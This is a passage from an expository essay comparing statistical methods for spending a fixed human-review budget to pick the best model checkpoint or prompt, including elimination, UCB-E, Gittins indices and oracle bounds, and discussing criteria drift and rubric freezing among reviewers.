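Khair and Komiyama judge a method by how fast its error probability falls as the budget grows, measured against H1 on the problem where the method does worst. For normal scores with equal variances, they prove that their method reaches at least 11/12 of the best rate any adaptive method could achieve, whatever the number of candidates. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches the full rate, while the original approaches only a quarter of it. So a team that cares about the worst case could gain almost nothing more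 from a better method, at least with a large budget. The logarithmic factor remains, because the best possible rate shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *K*.

The contrast between 11/12 and 1/4 exaggerates the difference for a typical team. By the same formulas, with 16 candidates the original reaches between 55% and 60% of the best possible rate, and the new timetable reaches at least 92%. Even with 1,000 candidates, the original would reach 38%. The error bound also holds for pass/fail marks, but the proof that the timetable is nearly optimal covers only normally distributed scores.

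Khair and Komiyama simulated both timetables 10,000 times on each of twelve problems. The new timetable had a lower error rate on ten of them, and the difference was statistically clear on nine. On a problem based on film ratings, for example, the error rate fell from 24.9% to 18.3%.

The new timetable did clearly worse than the original on one problem, which had 40 candidates, a budget of 8,000 reviews, and a true mean of 1 for the best candidate and 0.8 for each of the others. It picked the wrong candidate 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original. It made its first cut after 27 reviews per candidate instead of 53, and saved 2,023 reviews for each finalist instead of 1,054. But when every rival is equally close to the best candidate, the final comparison is no harder than the earlier ones, and the main risk is dropping the best candidate in the first few cuts.

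Making cuts still works better than an even split when the gaps are equal and the budget is 8,000 reviews. An even split would give each of the 40 candidates 200 reviews and pick the wrong one about 27% of the time. It keeps pace with elimination on equal gaps only when the budget is larger. At 8,000 reviews, the number of rivals matters more, because any of the 39 can win an even split by luck, while the first cut removes the best candidate only if it falls below all of them. The best timetable probably depends on where the candidates come from. Checkpoints from late in the same training run may all be close in quality, which favours the original timetable's gentler start. A mixed collection of prompts is more likely to contain many that are plainly bad, so the team can cut early.

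### Replaying real user studies

All these figures come from formulas and simulations. Losada, Elsweiler and colleagues (2021), in *A day at the races*, tested elimination on judgements from real people. They took three published user studies on search and recommendation and asked how much of the data each study could have done without. The studies compared:

- four designs for a page of health-related search results, in a laboratory study with 40 participants and 320 data points
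- two algorithms for offering pairs of recipes, with 136 participants online choosing which dish to cook, and 2,219 data points
- twelve ways of recommending similar films and six ways of recommending similar recipes, with crowd workers rating both the similarity of the suggestions and how likely they were to try them.

The films and recipes each had two kinds of rating, so there were six data sets. Losada and colleagues shuffled each into 20 random orders and fed the scores to five methods. They counted a result as an error if the method's winner differed from the winner of the full study.

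The methods they tested aim for a fixed level of confidence, so a team may not need its whole budget. In a Hoeffding race, the team computes a confidence interval for each candidate's average and drops any candidate whose upper limit is below the leader's lower limit. Median Elimination drops the worse half in each round, much like Sequential Halving.

| Data set | Hoeffding race: data saved | Hoeffding race: errors | Median Elimination: data saved | Median Elimination: errors |
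|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results page | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Recipe pairs | 1.9% | 0% | 72.4% | 0% |
| Films, similarity | 9.1% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Films, would try | 4.2% | 5% | 25.0% | 40% |
| Recipes, similarity | 15.0% | 0% | 42.6% | 5% |
| Recipes, would try | 7.3% | 0% | 42.5% | 20% |

The headline saving of 72.4% comes from the study with only two candidates, where there were no weaker candidates to drop early. Median Elimination gave both algorithms the same number of reviews and stopped after 612 data points, so the result mainly shows that the original study was larger than necessary. A fifth method, LUCB1, saved up to 78.7%, but it picked a different winner from the full study in 20% of the orders on that data set and in 30% on another.

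Losada and colleagues recommend the Hoeffding race because it almost never disagreed with the full study, but it is very cautious. In the running example, it would need more than 200 marks per checkpoint before it could drop one that passes 50% of the time, so with 60 each it would drop none. In their simulations, it saved nothing until each candidate had between 90 and 380 data points, depending on the problem. A fixed-budget method, which certifies nothing, can drop candidates much earlier.

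The error rates are rough estimates. With 20 orders, a method that made no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. Some of the errors also matter little. In the data on which films people would try, the two best methods scored 0.63 and 0.62, and Losada and colleagues note that even the full study leaves some doubt about which method is truly best.

The replays cannot show how people would have behaved if the study had adapted. Participants had already answered under the original plan, and shuffling their answers removes any trace of learning or tiredness. Losada and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study either effect. They add that participants probably would not notice a change of search algorithm, but might behave differently if the interface visibly changed. Reviewers of model outputs may not notice when a checkpoint disappears, but the mix of outputs they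 read still changes. In the last round of halving, they see outputs from only two checkpoints, usually the strongest. A reviewer who no longer sees bad outputs may start to mark the good ones more harshly.

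## Third view: choose each next review from the scores so far

An adaptive method uses the scores after every review to decide which candidate to review next, while elimination methods use them only when making a cut. The argument for adaptive methods is that a review matters only if it can help change which candidate the team keeps.

Suppose three checkpoints have 30 marks each, with 25 passes for A, 23 for B and 12 for C. Three failures in a row would put A behind B, and 12 straight passes would bring B level with A, but C would need 78. The next review should therefore go to A or B.

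No single review can change the leader here, so a method that looked only one review ahead would assign no value to any review. A better method has to treat each review as the possible start of a series. UCB-E, a well-known method, does this roughly by adding an uncertainty bonus to each candidate's score. Methods based on the Gittins index calculate the value of the whole series.

### A bonus for uncertainty

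Audibert and colleagues introduced UCB-E (short for "upper confidence bound, exploration") in the same paper as Successive Rejects. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, applied it to choosing between language models and between prompts. It starts with one review of each candidate, then works as follows:

1. Give each candidate an index equal to its average score + √(*a*/*n*), where *n* is the number of reviews it has had and *a* is a constant that the team sets.
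2. Review the candidate with the highest index, and update its index.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest average, leaving out the bonus.

A candidate can have a high index because it scores well or because it has had few reviews. Each review shrinks the candidate's bonus for having few reviews, so a weak candidate's index soon drops below the others and it stops getting reviews.

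Choosing *a* is difficult because the proven guarantee requires *a* = (25/36) · (*T* − *K*)/H1, and the team doesn't know H1. In the running example, this value is about 2.6. Zhou and colleagues set *a* to 1 because that worked best on all their data sets, but doing so is risky in the running example. The best checkpoint has about a 0.6% chance of passing only four of its first ten reviews. With *a* = 1, its index would then be 0.72. If the runner-up's average stayed near 70%, its index would still be above 0.73 when the budget ran out, so the best checkpoint would never get another review. With *a* = 2.6, the best checkpoint's index would be 0.91, and it would soon be reviewed again.

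Carpentier and Locatelli show how much it helps to know H1. A team with a good upper limit on H1 can use UCB-E to remove the factor of ln *K* that other methods cannot avoid. The guarantee is still very loose. In the running example, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% takes about 82,000 reviews with UCB-E, compared with about 4,500 with Successive Rejects.

If every checkpoint's average matched its true pass rate, UCB-E with *a* = 2.6 would give about 600 of the 960 reviews to the best checkpoint, 94 to the runner-up and 19 to each of the others. The runner-up would get far fewer reviews than the leader, even though the team needs to know its pass rate about as precisely. But if the runner-up takes the lead by luck, it then gets most of the reviews, and they tend to bring its average back down. UCB-E is therefore good at correcting scores that are too high. It is slower to correct scores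 that are too low, as the example with *a* = 1 shows.

### A price for each review

UCB-E spends the whole budget and treats every review as equally expensive. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) introduces GittinsEval, which accounts for costs and can stop early. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a probability distribution for each candidate's quality and updates it with each score.

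In the general version, the starting belief about a candidate's true mean is a normal distribution centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For pass/fail marks, this has the same weight as about six reviews averaging 50%. After 12 passes in 15 reviews (80%), the estimated pass rate is therefore 71%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

The index is based on a hypothetical choice between this candidate and a guaranteed alternative, such as a checkpoint known to pass 75% of the time. The team can pay for more reviews of the candidate, stop whenever it likes, and keep whichever of the two looks better. More reviews are worth paying for if the alternative is poor, but not if it is excellent. The Gittins index is the value of the alternative at which further reviews stop being worth their cost. A computer finds it by working backwards from the last possible review.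 The index is higher when the candidate's estimated score is higher, when the estimate is more uncertain, or when reviews are cheaper.

The team always reviews the candidate with the highest index, and stops when that candidate has already had all the reviews the plan allows it. The team has to choose how much to deduct from the score for each review. Xie and colleagues deducted 0.0001 per evaluation in their tests, so 100 evaluations offset one percentage point of accuracy. A larger deduction makes the method stop sooner.

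Under this model of beliefs and scores, no other rule gives a higher expected score after subtracting the cost of the reviews. But the proof assumes that the team may choose only a candidate that has had its full set of reviews. A benchmark's fixed number of questions defines that set, but a team that can always generate new outputs would have to set its own limit for each candidate. In practice, Xie and colleagues drop the requirement of a full set and recommend the candidate with the highest value of its estimated score minus one standard deviation, so that a few lucky marks aren't enough to win. The proof doesn't cover that choice or a team with a fixed budget.

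The tests used tables of existing scores rather than new reviews. Three tables had between 103 and 152 candidates and 805 or 1,000 questions. Others covered the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt for each subject. GittinsEval often reached almost zero regret after collecting 1% to 2% of all possible scores, and its stopping rule typically ended the search at 1% to 10%. With 122 candidates and 1,000 questions, 1% to 2% is an average of 10 to 20 scores per candidate, so such savings would matter to a team with a small budget.

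A new project might do less well, because Xie and colleagues used studies on the same benchmarks to help set the price and the batch sizes. The more successful of their two versions also took its starting beliefs from the average scores in the tables it was searching. A new project would need to get this information from earlier projects or a pilot study.

### The best division for someone who knows the answer

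Theorists judge how good an adaptive method could be by comparing it with the static oracle, an imaginary team that knows all the true means and uses them to set the best fixed proportions of reviews. The team must still identify the best candidate from the scores alone.

For normally distributed scores with variance σ², the error probability under fixed proportions shrinks roughly as exp(−*T* · rate). Goldberger gives the formula for a variance of 1, and with a general variance it becomes

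rate = the smallest value, over all rivals, of *w*b · *w*r/(*w*b + *w*r) · gap²/(2σ²)

Here *w*b is the best candidate's share of the budget and *w*r is the rival's. The rate depends on the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the best, so the oracle moves reviews from easy comparisons to hard ones until all are equally reliable. The best candidate gets the largest share because it is in every comparison.

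In the running example, if all the marks are treated as equally noisy, the oracle gives 36% of the reviews to the best checkpoint, 35% to the runner-up and about 2% to each of the others. The table compares this split with the other methods. The elimination rows apply when the top two reach the final, and the UCB-E row applies when the averages match the true pass rates.

| Method | Best | Runner-up | Each of the other fourteen, on average |
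|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sequential Halving | 225 | 225 | 36 |
| H1-balanced Successive Rejects | 274 | 274 | 29 |
| UCB-E (*a* = 2.6) | 600 | 94 | 19 |
| Static oracle | 344 | 336 | 20 |

With only 960 reviews, the oracle's proportions are not the best. After 20 reviews, a checkpoint that passes half the time has about a 0.4% chance of outscoring the best one by luck. There are fourteen such checkpoints, so the total risk of error is about 5%, compared with 1.4% for the earlier split of 270 reviews for each of the top two and 30 for each of the rest. The formula reflects only how fast the error shrinks as the budget grows, and having fourteen weak rivals instead of one doesn't change that speed. It also leaves out the fact that marks for a 50% checkpoint are noisier than marks for an 80% one. A team with a small budget should therefore treat the oracle as a theoretical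 benchmark and give weak candidates more reviews than it does.

### Why no method can match the oracle everywhere

Several published methods estimate the means during the reviewing and use them to steer towards the oracle's proportions. Their proportions converge to the oracle's, but Goldberger points out that their error probability does not necessarily shrink as fast. The likely reason is that mistakes come from the rare projects in which misleading early scores steer the method towards the wrong proportions.

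For some time, no one knew whether a better method could match the oracle on every problem. Carpentier and Locatelli proved in 2016 that a loss of a factor of ln *K* is unavoidable, but that loss is relative to H1 rather than the oracle. In *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, Degenne (2023) made the comparison with the oracle precise and showed that if any single measure of difficulty fully characterises the problem, it must be the oracle's. He also proved that no method matches the oracle on every problem with two pass/fail candidates. For normal scores, he proved the same only for at least e^(80/3) candidates, or about 380 billion.

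In July 2026, Goldberger proved it for three or more candidates, with pass/fail marks, normally distributed scores of known variance, and several other common score types. With two candidates and normally distributed scores of known variance, Neyman allocation already matches the oracle.

The proof is easiest to follow with three candidates. Suppose the scores collected so far show candidate 1 slightly ahead of candidate 2, with candidate 3 far behind. These scores could be misleading in two ways:

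- Candidate 2 is really the best, and the first two candidates' scores have put them in the wrong order. An oracle that knew the true means would have spent almost the whole budget on these two. To match it, the team must also give them practically 100% of its reviews.
- Candidate 3 is really the best by a wide margin, and its scores have been terrible by chance. To match the oracle in this case, the team must give candidate 3 at least 17% of its reviews.

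Being adaptive doesn't help, because the team sees the same scores in both cases and so has to divide its reviews in the same way. It would need 117% of its budget to match the oracle in both.

Each extra candidate adds a case in which that candidate is actually the best. The fourth requires 13% of the reviews, the fifth 11%, and the *j*th a share of 1/(1 + √(*j* − 1))². With 16 candidates, the total is about 210%. So every method needs about 2.1 times as many reviews as the oracle on some problem to reach the same error probability, at least when the budget is large. Goldberger's factor of 1 + (ln *K*)/8 is a simpler, weaker version of this sum.

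The proof uses extreme problems in which each candidate is vastly further behind than the one before it, and then one of them jumps to the top. Checkpoints from one training run are unlikely to look like this, so the theorem does not show that adaptive methods waste half the budget in practice. It also isn't an argument for the even split. Goldberger notes that for three or more candidates with equally noisy normal scores, a 2025 paper gives an elimination method that is at least as good as the even split on every problem and better on some, judged by how fast the error shrinks.

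### Converting a fixed-confidence method

With fixed confidence, a single method does match the oracle on every problem as the accepted risk becomes very small. The result differs from the fixed-budget one because success here means a low average number of reviews, which a few unlucky projects that run long hardly change. With a fixed budget, success means a low error probability, and unlucky projects account for all of the errors.

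Balagopalan and colleagues' conversion, FC2FB, turns a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one with only a logarithmic loss. Under one of its suggested settings, the team in the running example would run the original method in five stages of 192 reviews each, accepting a risk of error of 1 in 65,536 in the first, then 1 in 256, 1 in 16, 1 in 4 and 1 in 2.

Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound implies that even the 1 in 16 standard takes at least 514 reviews on average, while 1 in 4 takes at least 119. The team would probably have to wait until the fourth stage for an answer, and would then know only that the risk of a wrong answer is at most 25%. Successive Rejects is a much better choice for a plain problem of this size. The conversion is more useful when the problem has extra structure, for example when the team can predict scores from known features of the candidates or some candidates'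 scores are noisier than others. For several such problems, converting the best fixed-confidence method gives a better guarantee than previous fixed-budget methods had.

The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Goldberger's theorem concerns the exact rate at which the error shrinks, so a method that needs 2.1 times the oracle's budget does not meet its standard. The guarantee for FC2FB ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so it allows a loss of that size. Balagopalan and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have a method with the best possible rate on every problem.

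### Candidates that are harder to judge

Some candidates need more reviews because their scores vary more. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* gives the example of films. Some get similar ratings from everyone, while others get high ratings from their target audience and low ones from everybody else. A prompt's scores will also vary widely if it produces brilliant answers on some days and useless ones on others.

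The paper's rule gives the next review to the remaining candidate with the largest σ²/*n*, the variance of its average score. This makes all the averages in a round equally precise. For the two prompts with standard deviations of 10 and 30 points, the rule divides 100 reviews into 10 and 90. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, slightly worse than the 4 points under Neyman allocation.

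When the team doesn't know the variances, the method uses a deliberately high estimate of each one, so that a candidate whose first few scores happen to agree still gets enough reviews. For the estimate to hold with 95% confidence, each candidate needs at least 13 reviews in every round. In the running example, that is nearly all of the 15 reviews each checkpoint gets in the first round of Sequential Halving.

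Giving more reviews to checkpoints with noisier scores can be counterproductive for pass/fail marks. A checkpoint that passes half the time has the noisiest marks possible, so in the first round this rule would give about 15 reviews to each weak checkpoint and only 10 to the best one. Adjusting for noise makes more sense with graded scores, and for candidates that still have a chance of winning.

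### Tests on language models

Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E on six tables of scores for language models and prompts, with 50 trials on each. For two tables, an automated judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rated answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For the other four, software checked answers to school mathematics or everyday physics questions against the correct ones. Finding the best option was much harder in these tables than in the running example, with H1 between 966 and about 107,000, compared with 256.

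In one AlpacaEval table with 153 models, UCB-E needed 8% of the scores to pick the best model, or one that counted as equally good, in every trial. Methods that chose models or questions at random needed 80% to 90%. But 8% of this table is almost 10,000 scores, or about 64 per model, which is close to the 60 reviews per checkpoint that the team in the running example has.

The random methods needed such a high percentage partly because the table is finite. The best model is defined as the one with the highest average in the full table, so a method that reads every score is always right. A team reviewing new outputs can never have that certainty, however many it reviews.

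Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that predicts missing scores from existing ones, since models that do well on one question tend to do well on similar ones. On the hardest problems, this avoided scoring about another 10% of the table, but on the easy ones plain UCB-E was slightly better. Choosing one score at a time worked better than choosing 32 at once, and batches of 128 were much worse. A team that sends out a week's reviews in one batch would likewise lose some of the benefit.

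Two related methods choose which questions to annotate without changing the list of candidates. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents one called LLM Selector, which picks the question whose annotation should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Automated judges then compare each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 judged the text answers, and Prometheus-Vision judged answers about images.

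In tests on six benchmarks with a total of 151 models, LLM Selector needed 58%, 50% and 40% fewer questions than the strongest competing method to find the best model every time on three of the benchmarks. On the other three, it needed about as many. But each question requires a comparison for every model, even those already far behind. If people did the judging, one "annotation" on a benchmark with 68 models would mean 67 comparisons.

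The successor, SELECT-LLM, avoids this drawback by using reference answers, as Turrin and colleagues do. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) designed it to look for questions on which the models most likely to win give very different answers, since a question they all answer the same way doesn't help tell them apart.

SELECT-LLM was tested on 23 data sets with 156 models, using 1,000 random sets of questions from each data set. Both the models' answers and the reference answers came from existing benchmarks. SELECT-LLM needed fewer annotated questions than the strongest competing method on all 23 data sets, from 15% fewer on Russian–English translation to 82% fewer on news summaries. But on six data sets, a simpler rule that picked the questions with the least agreement between models did better for up to the first 16%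 of the budget, which matters most to a team with very few annotations.

People did not score the outputs in any of these tests. Durmazkeser and colleagues state that their 2026 study does not cover human preferences or other noisy feedback. Unlike a stored score, a person's score may depend on when the method asks for it. An adaptive method collects most of the leaders' scores late in the project, when the reviewers have already read hundreds of outputs.

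## Fourth view: let reviewers learn what to look for before ranking anything

The even split, elimination and adaptive allocation all treat a reviewer's mark as a noisy measurement of a fixed quality. On the fourth view, this is premature at the start of a project, because reviewers don't yet know what should count as a pass. They learn this by reading outputs, so the team should use part of its review budget for reading before it plans any sampling.

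Suppose that, in the running example, 15% of the runner-up's outputs are fluent and helpful but contain an invented quotation, while the best checkpoint never invents any. Reviewers who check quotations pass the runner-up 70% of the time, but those who haven't thought to check them pass it 85% of the time, more than the best checkpoint's 80%. With reviewers who don't check, adding reviews makes the team more likely to pick the wrong checkpoint. In a direct comparison, it does so about 76% of the time with 60 reviews per checkpoint and about 98% of the time with 480.

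### EvalGen and criteria drift

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several possible checks for each criterion. Each is either a piece of Python code or a prompt asking a language model for a true-or-false verdict.
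3. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the developer's marks. It then shows how many bad outputs the whole set catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails.

In a test on product descriptions, four EvalGen checks caught 73% of the bad outputs. Nine checks from an earlier tool, which chose its criteria without human help, caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On summaries of medical calls, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs.

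Shankar and colleagues then watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The standard task was to check the output of a model that picked out and described up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The task was simple, but the participants kept changing their minds about what they wanted.

Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant could not decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several went back to change earlier grades. One instead failed an output twice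 only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this change "criteria drift." People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria, so nobody can settle the criteria completely beforehand. The researchers also doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the specific outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing the standards.

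A study of nine people can show that criteria drift happens, even among experienced developers, and what it looks like, but not how common or how large it is. Even if the nine were a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 21% to 86%. They were volunteers who had answered a post about this very problem. Seven of them saw GPT-4's list of criteria before they graded anything, so some of the drift may just be people correcting a list they hadn't written. Nobody was choosing between candidates, so the study can't show whether drift would have changed a ranking. Forty minutes is also too short to tell whether criteria eventually settle.

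### How much do criteria change?

Later studies measured the change by asking people to judge the same material twice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label 30 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. The group included psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents. They labelled about 175 other dialogues over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again.

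The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for each technique stayed the same. For example, use of the broad label "liking" fell by 25%, while use of the more specific "labeling" rose by 46%.

The 65% figure alone is weak evidence of drift, because people are inconsistent even when their criteria haven't changed. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), an annotator who didn't know which items were repeats gave them the same score only 54% of the time, though 86% of repeat scores were within one point. The shift from broad labels to specific ones is more convincing evidence, since random inconsistency would not favour one direction.

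It is less clear that the later labels were better. Agreement between annotators barely improved. Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and asked it to label the dialogues from the middle of the project. Its overlap with the human labels scored 0.536 out of 1 when the examples were later ones and 0.521 when they were earlier ones. But the same annotators had labelled the middle dialogues after the organisers answered their questions about the first round, so the later labels may just be closer to the habits they had formed by then.

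Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found more stability in how reviewers weigh different qualities. Sixty-three researchers rated research ideas overall and on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, then did so again, typically about three weeks later. Their overall scores for an unchanged idea were only moderately consistent, but the weight each quality carried in the overall score did not change significantly.

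The researchers had all eight qualities from the start and could not add a ninth. The study could therefore detect a change in priorities, but not the discovery of a new kind of failure, which led the EvalGen participants to add criteria. A team that already has a well-tested list of criteria probably needs less preliminary reading than a team without one.

### Read first, compare later

Current practical guidance calls this preliminary reading "error analysis". *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) adapts the method from qualitative research. An expert in the subject reads records of people using the application, writes free-form notes on anything that went wrong, groups the notes into types of failure, and counts each type. In the version revised in September 2026, the expert reads at least 30 records before an AI agent starts looking for similar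 failures in the rest, because suggestions made too early can bias the expert's judgement.

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, also recommend that the expert read at least 100 records and continue until new ones no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing types.

This advice is for people improving a single application. A team comparing candidates can adapt it as follows:

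1. Take the same number of outputs from every candidate, hide which candidate produced each one, and write open-ended notes on them.
2. Turn the notes into a rubric, with a rule and some examples for each type of failure.
3. Grade the whole first batch again with the rubric, and rewrite any rule that proves unclear.
4. Freeze the rubric, and use it to score new outputs for the comparison.

Judging the criteria and the work at the same time is hard on reviewers. In the user study for *iRULER* (2026), a tool for writing rubrics and revising texts with them, one participant said it "felt like my brain was splitting in two" to judge the rubric and the essay together.

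The second grading should cover every output in the batch. In the evaluation of *MindTailor* (2026), a system for emotional support, the researchers revised the rubric when the five evaluators disagreed too much. They then asked for new scores only on the 40% of samples with the most disagreement, and mainly from the evaluators furthest from the middle score. This saves work, but it mixes scores from the old and new rubrics. It also tends to increase agreement even if the new rubric is no better, because an unusually high or low score is likely to be closer to the middle the second time.

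How much reading is enough depends on how rare the important failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 broad types of failure and 26 detailed ones. The researchers then drew random samples to see how quickly each type appeared:

| Failed runs sampled | Detailed types found, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
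| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all the broad types. But these runs already had labels, and a person reading without a list of types might overlook a failure in the text. The samples also contained only failures. In the running example, about 47% of outputs fail, so the team would need to read about 107 outputs to see 50 failures. That number of outputs is close to the minimum that Husain and Shankar recommend.

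Six outputs from each of the 16 checkpoints make a first batch of 96. Reading them and then going back to grade them would use 192 of the 960 reviews, if open-ended reading takes no longer than marking. An even split would then give each checkpoint 48 new reviews instead of 60. The chance of ranking the top two in the wrong order would rise from about 10% to about 13%. This small increase is worth accepting if the reading prevents a mistake like the one with the invented quotations.

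Reviewers who read some outputs before ranking may still miss a problem. If they read only six from the runner-up, there is a 38% chance that none contains an invented quotation. Some problems don't show up in reading at all. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with chatbots and reconsidered the ratings later. Some changed a rating because they had since tried the advice and found out how well it worked.

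### Better criteria, or overfitting?

Reviewers who change their criteria after reading answers may be learning what matters, or just adjusting to the particular answers they read. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, based on a study they ran in 2024. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers to three prompts in nutrition or algebra. They wrote some criteria after seeing only the prompt and others after reading three models' answers to it. Five language models did the same.

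Reading the answers revealed real problems. One dietitian saw an answer recommending diets that she considered harmful, and added a rule against them. But people also turned features of the answers into requirements. One answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added a rule that answers should give this verdict straight away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2.

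After reading outputs, experts, lay users and language models wrote criteria that were more alike than before, often because they all described the same visible features. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They ask how much of the apparent drift is genuine. They advise teams to have experts write their criteria before seeing outputs, then bring the experts back to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows.

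The study doesn't settle the question. A rule that answers should be easy to understand may be sensible, and the dietitians may have taken it for granted. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether either set of criteria led to more reliable scores. Their three answers per prompt are also far fewer than the 100 records Husain and Shankar recommend.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) provides some evidence of the same trade-off in software. It describes a method that learns a rubric from experts' comments on texts and then refines it. Refinement made the rubrics cover more of the criteria in a reference rubric, but in some of the six subject areas it also added more excessive or inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement improved in four of the six.

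When a team is comparing candidates, overfitting the rubric to the first batch is most dangerous if that batch comes mainly from one candidate. The rubric will then list that candidate's typical faults in detail, and reviewers will treat the candidate's habits as normal and miss another candidate's faults. Taking equal numbers of outputs from every candidate reduces this risk. The team can also ask the experts for a short list of criteria before they read anything, and record which criteria they add later.

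New outputs provide a more direct test. In the user study for *Evalet* (2025), a tool for inspecting automated evaluations, participants revised criteria to correct an AI judge's mistakes. The researchers then applied the revised criteria to a separate set of outputs with the same kinds of mistake, to see how many the judge now got right. Before the comparison begins, a review team can similarly test its rubric on outputs that weren't used to write it.

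### Changing the measure after seeing the scores

A team that can change its criteria after seeing results can unintentionally choose the ones that favour the candidate it prefers. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but the team hopes the newer one will win. With a single rubric, the newer one comes out ahead half the time. If the team tries three rubrics whose results are independent, the newer one comes out ahead on at least one of them seven times out of eight. Real rubrics overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.

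Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* found this kind of bias in hiring. Participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs stereotypically associated with one sex. They changed their view of what the job required to fit whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex. The bias may be weaker when people choose between checkpoints, because stereotypes are strong in hiring, but a developer who has spent a month on one checkpoint also has a preference.

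The usual replies are to hide each candidate's identity and to freeze the rubric. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that beliefs about who wrote a text bias how people and AI models judge its style, so hiding identity matters even when reviewers have no stake in the result. A reviewer may still recognise a checkpoint by its style. Replacing names with letters also doesn't help much if the people editing the rubric know that candidate B is losing, so they should not see running totals either.

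Freezing the rubric before the deciding round prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit that round's scores. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to disagreement, first tested its rubric in a pilot of 30 conversations. Raters disagreed too much about why a model had changed its position, so the researchers tightened the rubric and froze it before calculating any results for the full set. For example, raters now had to quote the model's words to support a finding that it had changed its position on principle, and unclear cases counted as giving in.

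The new rules also made the rubric stricter, and the researchers describe it as more conservative about finding that a model changed its position on principle. In a comparison, such a rule would count against a candidate that often produces unclear cases, so the team should decide before seeing the scores whether it wants that. Better agreement doesn't prove that a rubric is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

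Reviewers can freeze the rubric even if their criteria never fully settle, because it only has to be the same for every candidate in the comparison. If they discover a serious new failure during the deciding round, such as the invented quotations, they can write it down and finish with the old rubric, or add a rule and regrade every remaining candidate's outputs. Checking only the leader for the new failure would be unfair to it. *Agreement Without Alignment* includes a dated log of each change to the plan and the reason for it, which is a useful model for record-keeping.

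Reviewers can still come to read a criterion differently after its text is frozen. The two EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns still had a criterion called "proper noun". Hidden repeats and comparisons between early and later batches can help detect such changes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrases such as "X rather than Y" in research papers, used both checks. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying, and labelled a second batch after the researchers had analysed the first. Of 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave 61 the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. In the other annotator's labels, most of the patterns in the study were already visible in the first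 batch, but one appeared only in the second, after the analysis.

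## How many candidates to admit

All four views take the list of candidates as given, but a team often chooses how long that list is. It can save a checkpoint every day or every hour, and a language model can write any number of prompts. The best candidate on a longer list will probably be better, but each candidate gets fewer reviews, so the team is less likely to recognise the best one.

A team can't use error probability or simple regret to decide how many candidates to admit, because both compare its choice with the best candidate on the list. A team that admits only one candidate scores perfectly on both. Plant breeders, who face the same problem with new varieties and limited land, use a measure called gain, which is the average amount by which the chosen variety's true yield exceeds the average yield of the supply it came from.

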